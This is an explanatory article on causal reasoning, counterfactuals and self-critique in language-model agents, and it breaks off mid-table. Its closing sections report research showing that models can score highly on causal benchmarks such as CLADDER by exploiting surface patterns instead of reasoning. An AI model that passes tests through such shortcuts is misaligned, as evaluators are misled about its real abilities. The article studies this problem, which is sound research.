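# Causal reasoning, counterfactual analysis and self-critique in AI agents

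## What are causal reasoning, counterfactual analysis and self-critique?

Causal reasoning is working out what causes what, and so what an action would bring about. Counterfactual analysis is working out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Self-critique is finding and fixing mistakes in one's own work. All three often come up as goals for the next generation of AI agents. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl expected the combination of machine learning and causal models to become "the dominant paradigm of next generation AI". Language-model agents arrived later and were trained on text, with no explicit causal model built in.

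An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool might be a search engine, a command line or a program that starts and stops servers. The model writes a call, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next call. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, ran agents in a strict version of this loop. On each turn the model received the task, the data and the full history of its earlier calls, and had to reply with exactly one new call. A run ended when the model submitted an answer or reached a limit of 16 or 32 steps, depending on the tools it had. An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps, calls and results. An agent can draw conclusions about a cause, or about its own mistake, only from its trajectory, its training and any further calls it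 makes.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. The lowest level, association, covers questions about what we see, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom, or whether customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss. Anyone with enough records can answer these questions by counting. The notation is conditional probability, P(y | x), which means the probability of y among the cases where x occurred.

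Intervention concerns the effects of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin will get rid of a headache or what doubling a price will do to sales. We can't answer the second question from past sales figures alone, because whatever raised the price in the past may also have changed demand. The probability of y when somebody sets x from outside is written P(y | do(x)).

Counterfactuals, the top level, involve imagining what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose I took an aspirin and my headache went away. Would it have gone away without the aspirin? This question is about one particular headache, and we already know what happened to it.

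A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions, and a model that can answer those can also answer questions about associations. The reverse is usually not true. A drug trial measures a drug's average effect on patients, but nobody can rerun a patient's week to see what would have happened without the pill. A theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* shows that data from one of these levels almost never settle questions at a higher level.

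People new to the subject often find it hard to tell the upper two levels, intervention and counterfactuals, apart. The review *Causal Inference* (2025) illustrates the difference with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 if you call a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is as good as calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. Counterfactual analysis also uses the outcome: since you called heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, and calling tails would have won you $10,000.

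Interventional questions usually look forward and counterfactual ones usually look back, according to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026). *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), phrases them as "What if I do" and "What if I had done". But some questions about the future also need counterfactuals. *Causal Inference in Statistics*, a textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), gives the example of a plan to add 5 mg/l of insulin to whatever each patient already takes. The result depends on the dose each patient would have had anyway, so counterfactuals can express it but the do() notation cannot.

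The word "intervention" also has more than one meaning. Zhao and colleagues use it for any action that someone introduces into a written story, and they point out that a classical intervention instead alters the process that generates the data. A model can do well at predicting what happens next in a story without handling do(), the operator that represents a classical intervention.

### One system, three answers

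Suppose an agent runs a company's cloud servers and adds machines when traffic is high. Call traffic Z, the number of servers X and the hourly cost Y. Measure all three from a baseline, so that X = 0 means the usual number of servers and not an empty rack. Two equations describe the system:

X = Z + V

Y = 2X + 3Z + U

Traffic averages 1. V covers everything besides traffic that affects the number of servers, and U covers everything else that affects the cost. Both average 0. Z and V are independent normal variables with variance 1, and U is independent of both. The cost equation includes traffic as its own term because busy hours also use bandwidth and storage.

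A set of equations like this is a structural causal model. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term. (The equation for traffic is just 1 plus noise.) The equals sign works in one direction only. In *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) uses a three-variable system of the same form and reads each equation as a natural process that assigns a value to the variable on the left. You could rearrange the second line algebraically to put X on the left, but that would not make the bill a cause of the servers.

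The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from traffic to servers, from traffic to cost and from servers to cost. The graph leaves out the numbers 2 and 3, which is often convenient because people tend to know what affects what long before they know by how much. Traffic is a confounder, meaning that it is a common cause of servers and cost and would make the two correlate even if servers were free.

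In seeing, an analyst picks out the hours in the logs when X happened to be 0 and averages their cost. Since 2X is zero in those hours, their expected cost depends only on traffic, Z. X averages 1, and half of its variance comes from traffic and half from V. When X is 0, it is 1 below its average, and on average half of that shortfall comes from traffic, so the expected Z is 0.5. The expected cost is therefore 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

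Now the company overrides the agent and holds X at 0 in every hour, whatever the traffic. This intervention, written do(X = 0), replaces the first equation with X = 0 and removes the graph's arrow from traffic to servers. Nothing else changes. Customers keep coming at their usual rate, and Z still averages 1. The expected cost is 3, twice the 1.5 that a manager would have budgeted from the logs.

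In the logs, each extra unit of servers goes with 3.5 extra units of cost, but adding a unit raises cost by only 2. The whole difference of 1.5 arises because the agent ran fewer servers when traffic was low, and low traffic also reduced cost.

If the logs record traffic, the analyst can get to 3 without touching a server. She finds the expected cost at X = 0 separately for each level of traffic, then averages those figures using the ordinary frequency of each level, including the busy ones. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call this the adjustment formula:

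P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summing over the values z of the confounder

Their own example shows that confounding can reverse an apparent effect as well as exaggerate it. In a group of 700 patients, men recovered more often with a drug than without it (93% against 87%), and so did women (73% against 69%). Most of the people who took the drug were women, who recovered less often either way, so the drug looks harmful in the pooled figures, with about 78% of takers recovering against 83% of the rest. Adjusting for sex gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, a benefit of five percentage points. The calculation is easy once you know what to adjust for, but that depends on the causal graph, and the data alone do not settle it. If the third variable had been blood pressure measured after treatment, which the drug itself changes, adjusting for it would have given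 the wrong answer and the pooled table the right one. When the confounder is missing from the records and no other measured variable can stand in for it, the usual solution is to randomise, which here would mean setting X at random for a while and reading the bills.

In one hour, X was 1, Z was 2 and the cost was 9. The counterfactual question is what the cost would have been in that hour if X had been 0. The textbook gives three steps for answering it: abduction, action and prediction.

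1. Infer the noise from the facts. The cost equation gives 9 = 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 + U, so U = 1. Something outside the model, perhaps a price surge, added 1 to the bill that hour.
2. Change X. Drop the equation for X and put X = 0 in its place, exactly as for do().
3. Recompute, keeping the traffic and the noise of that hour. The cost is 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 7.

So the answer is 7, whereas the general policy of holding servers at baseline gives 3. The answer is higher because the hour was busier than average and unlucky, and both facts carry over into the imagined version of that hour.

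A shortcut from Pearl gives the same figure. In a linear model, the counterfactual outcome is the outcome given the evidence plus the causal effect of X times the change in X, which here is 9 + 2 × (0 − 1) = 7. The formula also works with less evidence. If all we know from the logs for a group of hours is that X was 3, their expected cost is 12. With X at 0, they would have cost 12 + 2 × (0 − 3) = 6 on average. This is above 3 because they were busy hours.

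Nobody can check the 7 by observation, because the hour is over. Its accuracy depends on the equations, though some mistakes in them matter more than others. Suppose the analyst wrongly believed that traffic adds 4 per unit instead of 3. She would infer U = −1 in the first step, but the third step would still give 7, because traffic stays the same and the inferred noise offsets the error. If she believed that each unit of servers changes the result by 1 instead of 2, she would get 8. In a model with only additive effects, then, she only needs to be right about the effect of the variable she imagines changing. In most real systems, mistakes about other effects can also change the answer.

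### Recalling causes, deriving effects and finding the structure

A language model can give a correct causal answer without doing any of this arithmetic. For example, it can repeat that smoking causes lung cancer, a claim found in thousands of documents in its training data. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such empirical knowledge (the paper's example is that touching a hot stove burns you) from pure causal reasoning, which follows formal rules that apply to any variables. One such rule is that a correlation between A and B does not by itself make A a cause of B. When test questions stay close to familiar facts, a model that only recites will look like one that reasons. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier nickname for models that only recite, "causal parrots".

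The server example can be adapted to separate causal reasoning from causal knowledge. If traffic, servers and cost are renamed A, B and C, or given nonsense names, and the equations stay the same, someone who derives the answers still gets 1.5, 3 and 7, but someone who relies on knowing how data centres behave can no longer use that knowledge. This doesn't make knowledge inferior, since most everyday causal questions come without equations, and a good doctor knows the dangers of smoking without having to derive them from scratch. But it is a different ability from reasoning, and it fails on questions that the training data don't cover.

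Causal discovery tries to find the causal structure that causal reasoning takes as given. A classic method, the PC algorithm, begins by linking every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if they are independent, either outright or once a third variable is known. Then it works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can, starting where two unlinked causes share an effect.

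This method could not direct any of the arrows in the server example, because every pair of variables stays linked after controlling for the third. If U is also normally distributed, there are six ways to direct the arrows without making a loop. Each can reproduce the logs exactly, including some in which servers cause traffic. Deb and colleagues build their benchmark around this limit. Observation narrows the candidates to a class of graphs, and narrowing them further takes extra assumptions or an intervention. Here, one experiment would settle the direction of the disputed arrow. If X were set at random for a few days, traffic would not respond.

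Most people already know that a website's server count doesn't attract customers, so they would not bother with the experiment. A language model could use the same background knowledge to draw the arrow from the variable names alone, but it is doubtful that this counts as discovery. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) warns that once a model's output enters the search, a causal link in the result may come from the data, the training text, the wording of the prompt, common scientific belief or an invented explanation, and the reader cannot tell which. This hardly matters for servers and traffic, but it matters a great deal for a new drug, because the common belief may be what the study set out to check.

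### The self-critique loop

In a self-critique loop, a model produces an answer, criticises it and revises it, one or more times. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) describes the best-known early version, a 2023 method named Self-Refine, in the same three steps. A fourth step, which descriptions often skip, is deciding which answer to keep. This matters because a revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The simplest rule is to keep the last answer. Another is to keep the original unless the critique names a definite error. A third is to let a verifier choose, where a verifier is a program, model or person that judges whether an answer is correct.

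In the server example, the company might ask its agent what the average hourly cost will be if it keeps the number of servers at baseline. The agent searches the logs for hours with X = 0 and answers 1.5. Its critique might be that those hours had low costs partly because traffic was light, and that fixing the number of servers will not reduce traffic. The agent then revises its answer by averaging over all levels of traffic, which gives 3. It compares the two answers, finds no fault with the second and keeps it.

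The critique in that story combined several tasks that Li separates. Detection means judging whether a solution is wrong. Localisation means identifying the first wrong step. Correction means producing a new solution that ends in the right answer. At least in old models, the ability to detect errors can differ widely from the ability to correct them. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its wrong solutions but corrected only 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku detected 10% and corrected 29%. A model can evidently correct an error that it would not have detected. Li used an answer key to select only wrong solutions for correction, so these figures don't show how often the same request would have made a right solution wrong.

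Li's definitions also use the final answer to determine whether a solution contains an error, which is convenient for scoring but slightly too generous. For example, if the server agent is asked about holding X at 1 instead of 0, it can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The logged hours with X = 1 cost 5 on average. Setting X to 1 also gives an expected cost of 5, because 1 is the average value of X and hours with that value have average traffic. An agent that confuses observing X = 1 with setting X to 1 will therefore answer correctly. A critic that checks only the answer will miss the mistake, which will go unnoticed until someone asks about another value.

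The information used in a critique matters as much as who writes it. In intrinsic self-correction, the model rereads and reconsiders its work without any new information from outside. External feedback is information the model did not generate itself, such as a test result, a proof checker's verdict or a retrieved document. If the server agent rechecks its calculation, that is intrinsic self-correction. If it holds X at 0 for a random sample of hours and the bills average 3, the bills are external feedback, and they are not affected by whatever misunderstanding produced the 1.5.

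External feedback is easy to mistake for self-critique. Even telling a model only that its answer is wrong is external feedback, and so is using an answer key to stop the loop once the model answers correctly. The distinction is harder to draw for agents because they receive tool results throughout a run. An agent that reruns a test after a change gets new information, while one that rereads an old result does not, though rereading may help with something it overlooked. Evaluating a claim that a system "corrects itself" therefore requires checking where the information came from.

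### How a critique depends on causes and counterfactuals

An agent can do little with the bare verdict that its answer is wrong. A useful critique has to identify what made the answer wrong, which is a causal claim about the agent's own work, and what change would have made it right, which is a counterfactual claim. Pearl cites a similar test from civil law, under which a defendant is responsible for an injury if it would probably not have occurred but for the defendant's action. For a failed trajectory, the test is whether the task would have succeeded but for a particular step. Zhao and colleagues list the analysis of system failures among the practical uses of counterfactual reasoning. They describe a system, AgenTracer, that produces examples of diagnosed failures partly by counterfactual replay, which means going back over a run with something in it changed.

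The three steps from the server example also apply to such a replay. Suppose an agent failed at step 30 and suspects step 12. Action means replacing step 12 with a better one, and prediction means letting the rest of the run play out. Abduction, which is easy to forget, means keeping everything else about that run the same, including the web pages, the server outages and the random draws in the model's choice of words. If the agent simply starts again from step 12 and succeeds, it may have fixed the cause, or it may have been luckier at step 20. Many such reruns will estimate how often runs with the better step succeed, which is a useful interventional question but not quite the same as what caused this failure. The but-for test can also miss causes. If steps 12 and 17 would each have ruined the task alone, correcting either one leaves the failure in place, so the test identifies neither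 as a cause.

An agent can also correct some errors without diagnosing them, by discarding its answer and solving the problem again. If the errors are careless, the second attempt will often be right. Li suspects that this is how some models fix errors they never recognised. Retrying may be enough for a short arithmetic problem. It works much less well when the run took six hours or an early step deleted a file, and it doesn't fix a mistake the agent makes every time. An agent that reads 1.5 off the logs because it mistakes seeing for doing will most likely do the same on a fresh attempt.

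## Does an agent need a causal model?

The server agent that reads 1.5 off its logs knows how servers and cost vary together, but not how the system produces them. A causal model would correct its error. Some capable agents may not need one, though, since people and machines do a great deal by habit. Several theorems from 2024 onwards show that an agent does need one under certain conditions.

### What observation leaves open

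The background to these results is the causal hierarchy theorem of Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which states that data from one of Pearl's levels almost never settle questions at a higher one. This holds even if you know every observational probability exactly, because another causal model fits those probabilities equally well and gives a different answer about some intervention. "Almost never" means that if you drew the model's numbers at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of an exception would be zero.

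A longer log would therefore not help the server agent. The theorem limits what can be learned from observation alone. It does not prevent an analyst who already knows the causal graph from using the adjustment formula, or anyone from running an experiment. Whether an agent needs the interventional answers to act well is a separate question.

### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know to keep making good decisions after its environment changes. Their agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Somebody then alters the environment, for example by fixing a variable, adding a constant to it, or choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. Its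 regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable.

If the agent has zero regret under every change of this kind, its decisions alone determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence its utility. If the regret is small but not zero, they determine an approximation, which may be missing weak causal links and whose error grows in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change.

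The proof infers causal probabilities from the point at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent forecasts whether traffic will be high or low and scores 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Promotions and high traffic tend to coincide, but an observer doesn't know which causes which. The observer tells the agent that the company will run a promotion with probability q and will otherwise force traffic to be low. When q is near 0 the agent forecasts low, but as q rises it switches to high, say at q = 0.625. An optimal forecaster switches when the probability of high traffic is one half, so 0.625 × P(high | do(promotion)) = 0.5, which gives P(high | do(promotion)) = 0.8.

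The observer then does the same with a cancelled promotion, mixing it with forced high traffic if necessary. If that probability is 0.3, it differs from the first figure, so promotions affect traffic. If traffic had caused promotions instead, forcing or cancelling one would not have changed traffic, and the two figures would have matched. The observer learns this without measuring traffic. The full proof works backwards from the utility through its causes in the same way. Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each.

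Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. To judge risk well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

These conditions are demanding because the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. The second condition fits a forecaster or a diagnostician but excludes most of what an agent with tools does. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the result to tasks where the agent's decision does affect those parts of the environment.

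### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. The agent acts over many steps. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The environment has finitely many states, its transition probabilities don't change over time, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the whole state. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

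The proof asks the agent to pick between two incompatible goals. Suppose restarting a crashed server works 70% of the time. The agent must restart it on ten separate crashes, and its first action commits it either to "at most r successes" or to "more than r". With r = 6, the better choice is "more than 6", which happens 65% of the time. With r = 7 it is "at most 7", at 62%. An optimal agent therefore switches at 7, which tells the observer that the success probability is about 7 in 10. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, and more trials narrow the estimate. For a true probability P, the error in the estimate P̂ satisfies

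|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimated probability of a transition that happens half the time must be within about 0.105 of the true value. For a transition that happens once in a thousand times, the bound is 0.0067, more than six times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the performance requirement while knowing next to nothing about rare events, which is a serious gap if one of those events is the deletion of a database.

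Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of them failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents managed longer goals.

Under this theorem, an agent needs less causal knowledge than under the 2024 one. An agent that knows how each action changes the state can plan for any goal without knowing whether, within a single state, X causes Y or Y causes X. It needs that knowledge only when somebody changes the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals.

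### Average performance, hidden states and the good regulator

Real agents do badly on some tasks, choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the results to all three conditions by treating prediction as betting. The agent bets on whether an outcome will follow a sequence of actions. If w is the probability that it places the worse bet, and m is the distance of the outcome's true probability from one half, its proportional loss is

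regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For an outcome with probability 0.8, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An agent that loses only 3% on such bets therefore chooses the wrong side at most 4% of the time. When an outcome is close to a coin flip, the agent loses almost nothing by betting wrongly, so we can learn little from its performance there.

Memory matters when two situations look the same but have different histories. A dashboard might show identical figures whether or not a disk failed an hour ago. If the right bet depends on whether the disk failed, an agent whose memory has merged the two histories must lose one of the bets. To perform well on average, it must therefore remember the difference. It does not need to know the true hidden mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same observations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*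 (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in a similar direction.

Nayebi proves that even an agent that is optimal on all the test goals, and whose choices reveal every interventional probability, need not know what would have happened under a different action. For example, two repairs that each fix half of all crashes might fix the same half or opposite halves. An agent that gets one try per crash does just as well without knowing which. But when repair A fails, repair B would never have worked in the first case and would always have worked in the second. Diagnosing a failed run requires this kind of counterfactual knowledge, which general competence doesn't guarantee.

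The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, is a famous precursor to these theorems. People usually quote it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In the November 2026 essay *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi points out that the "model" can be trivial. On an easy task, an agent that always takes the same action can succeed without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues similarly object that Conant and Ashby showed only that the regulator follows a deterministic rule, which could be "always do nothing".

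The newer theorems avoid this problem by requiring goals that a trivial rule can't achieve. They don't extend to one-step goals, for which Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. A thermostat, for example, regulates a room by comparing the temperature with a set point, without a model of how heating works. A benchmark on which one answer is nearly always right would have the same flaw, since always giving that answer would score well.

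### From the theorems to a language model

All of these results are conditional. They show that if an agent performs to a given standard across a given range of tasks, its behaviour encodes a model. None of the papers tests a language model against its bound. A high score on familiar tasks does not meet the conditions, which require good performance under every change of a certain kind or on a specific family of diagnostic goals. The server agent could run the company's machines well for years on a confounded rule, as long as nobody changed how the company assigns servers.

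I find the theorems more useful in reverse.

An agent without a causal model must do badly after some change or on some goal, however good its record. These results don't identify that change or goal, or show how likely it is to come up.

These proofs also don't show that an agent can put its model into words. In the forecasting example, the observer worked out the 0.8 from the agent's choices, and the agent may never have represented that number in a form it could report. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Asking a language model what causes what is therefore a different test, and the result need not match how well the model acts. Recovering a world model from an agent's behaviour also takes many tests. Nayebi puts the number of diagnostic goals in the 2025 proof on the order of n × actions × states²,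 which is about 100,000 for 50 trials in the small 20-state environment. An agent that works with files and web pages has far more than 20 states, so it would require many more goals.

The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent can't gather data after the change, but many language-model agents can. An agent in an unfamiliar system may inspect it, run a test and learn the relevant effect, so it needs to know how to learn a causal model but doesn't need to start with one.

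### Can a model learn causes from text?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models "cannot be causal" and only sometimes appear to be. They describe a meta structural causal model, whose variables hold facts about other causal models. For example, an ordinary weather model might contain altitude and temperature, while a meta model would contain the statement that altitude affects temperature. Such statements appear in text in regular patterns, so a language model can learn to repeat the right one without connecting it to actual altitudes or temperatures. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this explains the cases where models succeed. The models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, were weak even at repeating causal facts.

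The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't show that text-trained models can't have causal knowledge, because text contains the results of experiments. The theorem limits what can be inferred from observing the servers. A report that the company held its servers at baseline for a month, and that the bills averaged 3, is interventional information, so someone who reads it no longer has to infer the effect from logs.

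This reply doesn't fully answer the parrot argument, because a parrot could recite experimental results too. The harder case is a system that nobody has written about. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) gives evidence that an agent can learn methods for finding and using causes from passive data alone, interacting with anything only at test time. Explanations in the training data helped. The experiments rely on simplifying assumptions, and the paper's stated expectation is that agents that also learn by acting will develop more robust strategies.

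Richens and Everitt also cite as evidence a small GPT model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model formed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution. The model was therefore doing more than reciting moves, but Othello has a small board and exact rules, while most causal questions involve systems that are larger and less precisely defined.

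Both sides accept that text supplies many causal facts, so they disagree less than their slogans suggest. The open question is whether a model can go beyond those facts. Researchers can test this with formal problems that use invented variables, provided the model can't exploit shortcuts in the test, or with live experiments.

### Giving the agent a causal graph

If an agent might lack a causal model, a developer could supply one. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027; released October 2026) tests this with agents that coordinate several components, such as payment and shipping. The tests use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Some agents received the true causal graph. Others used the paper's own system, CausalCompose, which infers links between components from records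 of actions and responses. Before each action, CausalCompose checks the prerequisites and predicted effects, and afterwards it compares the prediction with the result.

| Agent's world model | ALFWorld | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.79% | 38.10% | 18.19% |
| Learned from recorded sequences | 37.31% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| True causal graph | 42.54% | 52.38% | 23.81% |
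| CausalCompose | 49.55% | 54.86% | 39.05% |

The true causal graph added 14 points on the shop tasks but only one success on the 134 household tasks. On the airline tasks, the true graph did worse than a model with no causal structure. CausalCompose did best in every setting, but it also checks and revises actions, so its lead isn't due to causal knowledge alone.

A follow-up by Song and Cai on τ-bench's customer-service dialogues helps to explain the uneven results. They highlighted the agent's current goal in the prompt without changing the causal graph. Success rose from 45% to 75% with the true graph and from 45% to 60% with an inferred graph. The agent apparently already had the information it needed but had not used it. In another comparison, telling the agent promptly about the results of its actions raised success from 45% to 55%.

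A synthetic test shows how much a causal model can matter when an agent uses it. As Song and Cai strengthened a hidden confounder, the squared error of the sequence model rose from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of the true causal model stayed at about 0.040. The gap between 1.5 and 3 in the server example is a smaller version of the same effect. The agent test results are weaker evidence. Song and Cai do not name the language model, and they advise treating results without confidence intervals as diagnostic. Several of the retail scores are exact multiples of 1/21, which suggests a sample of around 21 tasks, in which case the 14-point gain would be three tasks.

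In *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents' Actions*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had the language model write its own causal graph. Their agent uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft with 22 achievements. At each step, the model lists the relevant variables, marks which affect which, and adds the result to its description of the situation. A second module compares the reward for the chosen action with the rewards for waiting, doing the opposite and doing something random. It converts each difference to a number between 0 and 1, averages the three, and asks for a new action if the average is 0.5 or less. The average is 0.5 when all four actions earn the same reward, so the agent also reconsiders when its choice makes no immediate difference to the reward.

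After a million steps in the game, the full system scored 20.4% on a measure that rewards succeeding evenly across the achievements. It scored 16.4% without the causal graph, 17.8% without the comparison of actions, and 15.6% without either. An earlier method that gives a language model fixed causal knowledge scored 18.9%. Achievement Distillation, a learning method built around the game's achievements, scored slightly higher than the full system, at 21.8%, and human experts scored 50.5%. With five million steps, Fu and colleagues' system reached 36.1%.

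Both parts seem to help, but the ablations only remove them and never substitute a wrong graph, so some of the gain may come from making the model describe the situation more fully. The counterfactuals are also not quite counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, which concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The system instead copies the game, tries each alternative in the copy and observes the reward before it commits to an action. The answers therefore come from the simulator rather than the model's own reasoning, and an agent about to email a customer or delete a file can seldom test the action in a copy of its environment first.

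## Do models solve formal causal problems or exploit patterns in the tests?

Two benchmarks from 2023, CLADDER and Corr2Cause, are designed to test causal reasoning separately from causal knowledge. In both, a program writes the questions and computes the answers, so researchers can produce new questions that no model has memorised. But the program's questions follow recurring patterns, and a model trained on enough of them may learn those patterns instead of the reasoning.

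### How the programs write questions

A CLADDER question has four ingredients, according to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025): a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query, an engine that computes the answer, and a template that turns it all into English. The queries come in ten types and cover all three of Pearl's levels. Here is an item in the same style:

> In a self-contained world, the only causal links are that promotions directly affect traffic and traffic directly affects cost. The probability of a high cost is 30% in hours without a promotion and 80% in hours with one. Will running a promotion increase the chance of a high cost?

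The answer is yes. To derive it, you check the graph for a common cause of promotions and cost, find none, and conclude that observing a promotion and setting one are equivalent here. Then you compare 80% with 30%. Someone who ignores the graph and only compares the numbers also answers yes.

Corr2Cause tests whether models can tell which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. Jin and colleagues generated every distinct causal graph with two to six variables, 6,325 in all, and grouped the graphs that imply the same correlations and independences. Each question describes one group's correlations and independences in words and proposes a causal relation, such as "A directly causes B". The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph in the group.

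If A, B and C are related like the variables in the server example, "A directly causes B" is invalid, because the arrow runs from B to A in some of the six possible graphs. If A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, the only graph that fits has C as their common effect, so "A directly causes C" is valid. Knowledge of the world doesn't help answer any of the roughly 208,000 questions.

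### From near chance to above 90%

Fewer than a fifth of the claims in Corr2Cause are valid, so always answering "invalid" gives about 85% accuracy. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid claims the model identifies. Always answering "invalid" scores 0. In April 2023 GPT-4 scored 29.1, while random guessing scored 20.4.

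After training on the dataset, RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model than GPT-4, scored 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Neither change affects the logic, so much of what the model had learned was the wording.

Later models did much better without any fine-tuning on the questions. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) led five models through the PC algorithm one step at a time. This improved their results, which held up when variables were renamed or questions reworded. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) compared a single prompt describing the algorithm with a separate prompt for each of its four stages. The separate prompts raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini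 from 66.3 to 83.8 and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 64.6 to 79.8. Because both papers supplied the method, they show that models can follow a causal discovery procedure but not that they would choose the right one unprompted.

On CLADDER, where guessing gives 50%, early models did only slightly better than chance. In a 2026 retest, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 55.5% and GPT-4 scored 71.0%. Models now score above 90% with reasoning, which means writing out their working before answering. GPT-5.2 scored 91.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% with reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% with it and 84.4% without it.

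### What a random forest can learn

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. For the retest, reported in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, they generated 9,866 new CLADDER questions and looked for ways to answer them without causal reasoning.

They found several. A model can answer nearly all questions about average treatment effects, like the promotion item above, by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the text contains as many as seven probabilities. Questions about collider bias are easier still. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and looking only at cases where it occurred can make its causes correlate. In CLADDER, the answer is always no if the question is whether one of those causes affects the other, and always yes if the question is whether one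 does not affect the other, regardless of the correlation given in the question.

Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees, using only surface features such as the length of the question, a few of its probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase" or "overall". It scored 87% on questions it had not been trained on. They also fine-tuned four open-weight language models that had scored between 52% and 64% beforehand. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. The 3-billion-parameter model improved about as fast as the 32-billion one. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were learning surface patterns.

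Commercial models may well have had similar training, since copies of CLADDER have been public since 2023. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the new questions as on the four public sets, so it probably hadn't memorised particular answers. It could still have learned patterns in the questions the generator produces.

The next experiments removed parts of the questions. Deleting the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered the scores of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting one or all of the given probabilities lowered scores further, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues argue that a model doing formal causal reasoning should have fallen to 50% once the answer was impossible to calculate.

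They also removed single tokens (words or parts of words) from questions to GPT-5.2 and ran each version 100 times. In one question that the model always answered correctly, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero. On a nearly identical question about other variables, its accuracy was 8% before any deletion.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that exposure to CLADDER and learned surface patterns are the most likely explanation for the high scores. Some earlier evidence suggests otherwise. The CLADDER paper reports almost no change in performance when nonsense words replace the benchmark's nouns. Clarke and colleagues cite an analysis of several reasoning benchmarks that ranked CLADDER among the least open to shortcuts based on surface patterns.

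### Do the models use these shortcuts?

Language models may not use the same shortcuts that a random forest can learn. If they do, they should do well and badly on the same kinds of questions as the forest. The study's breakdown by question type allows a rough check.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
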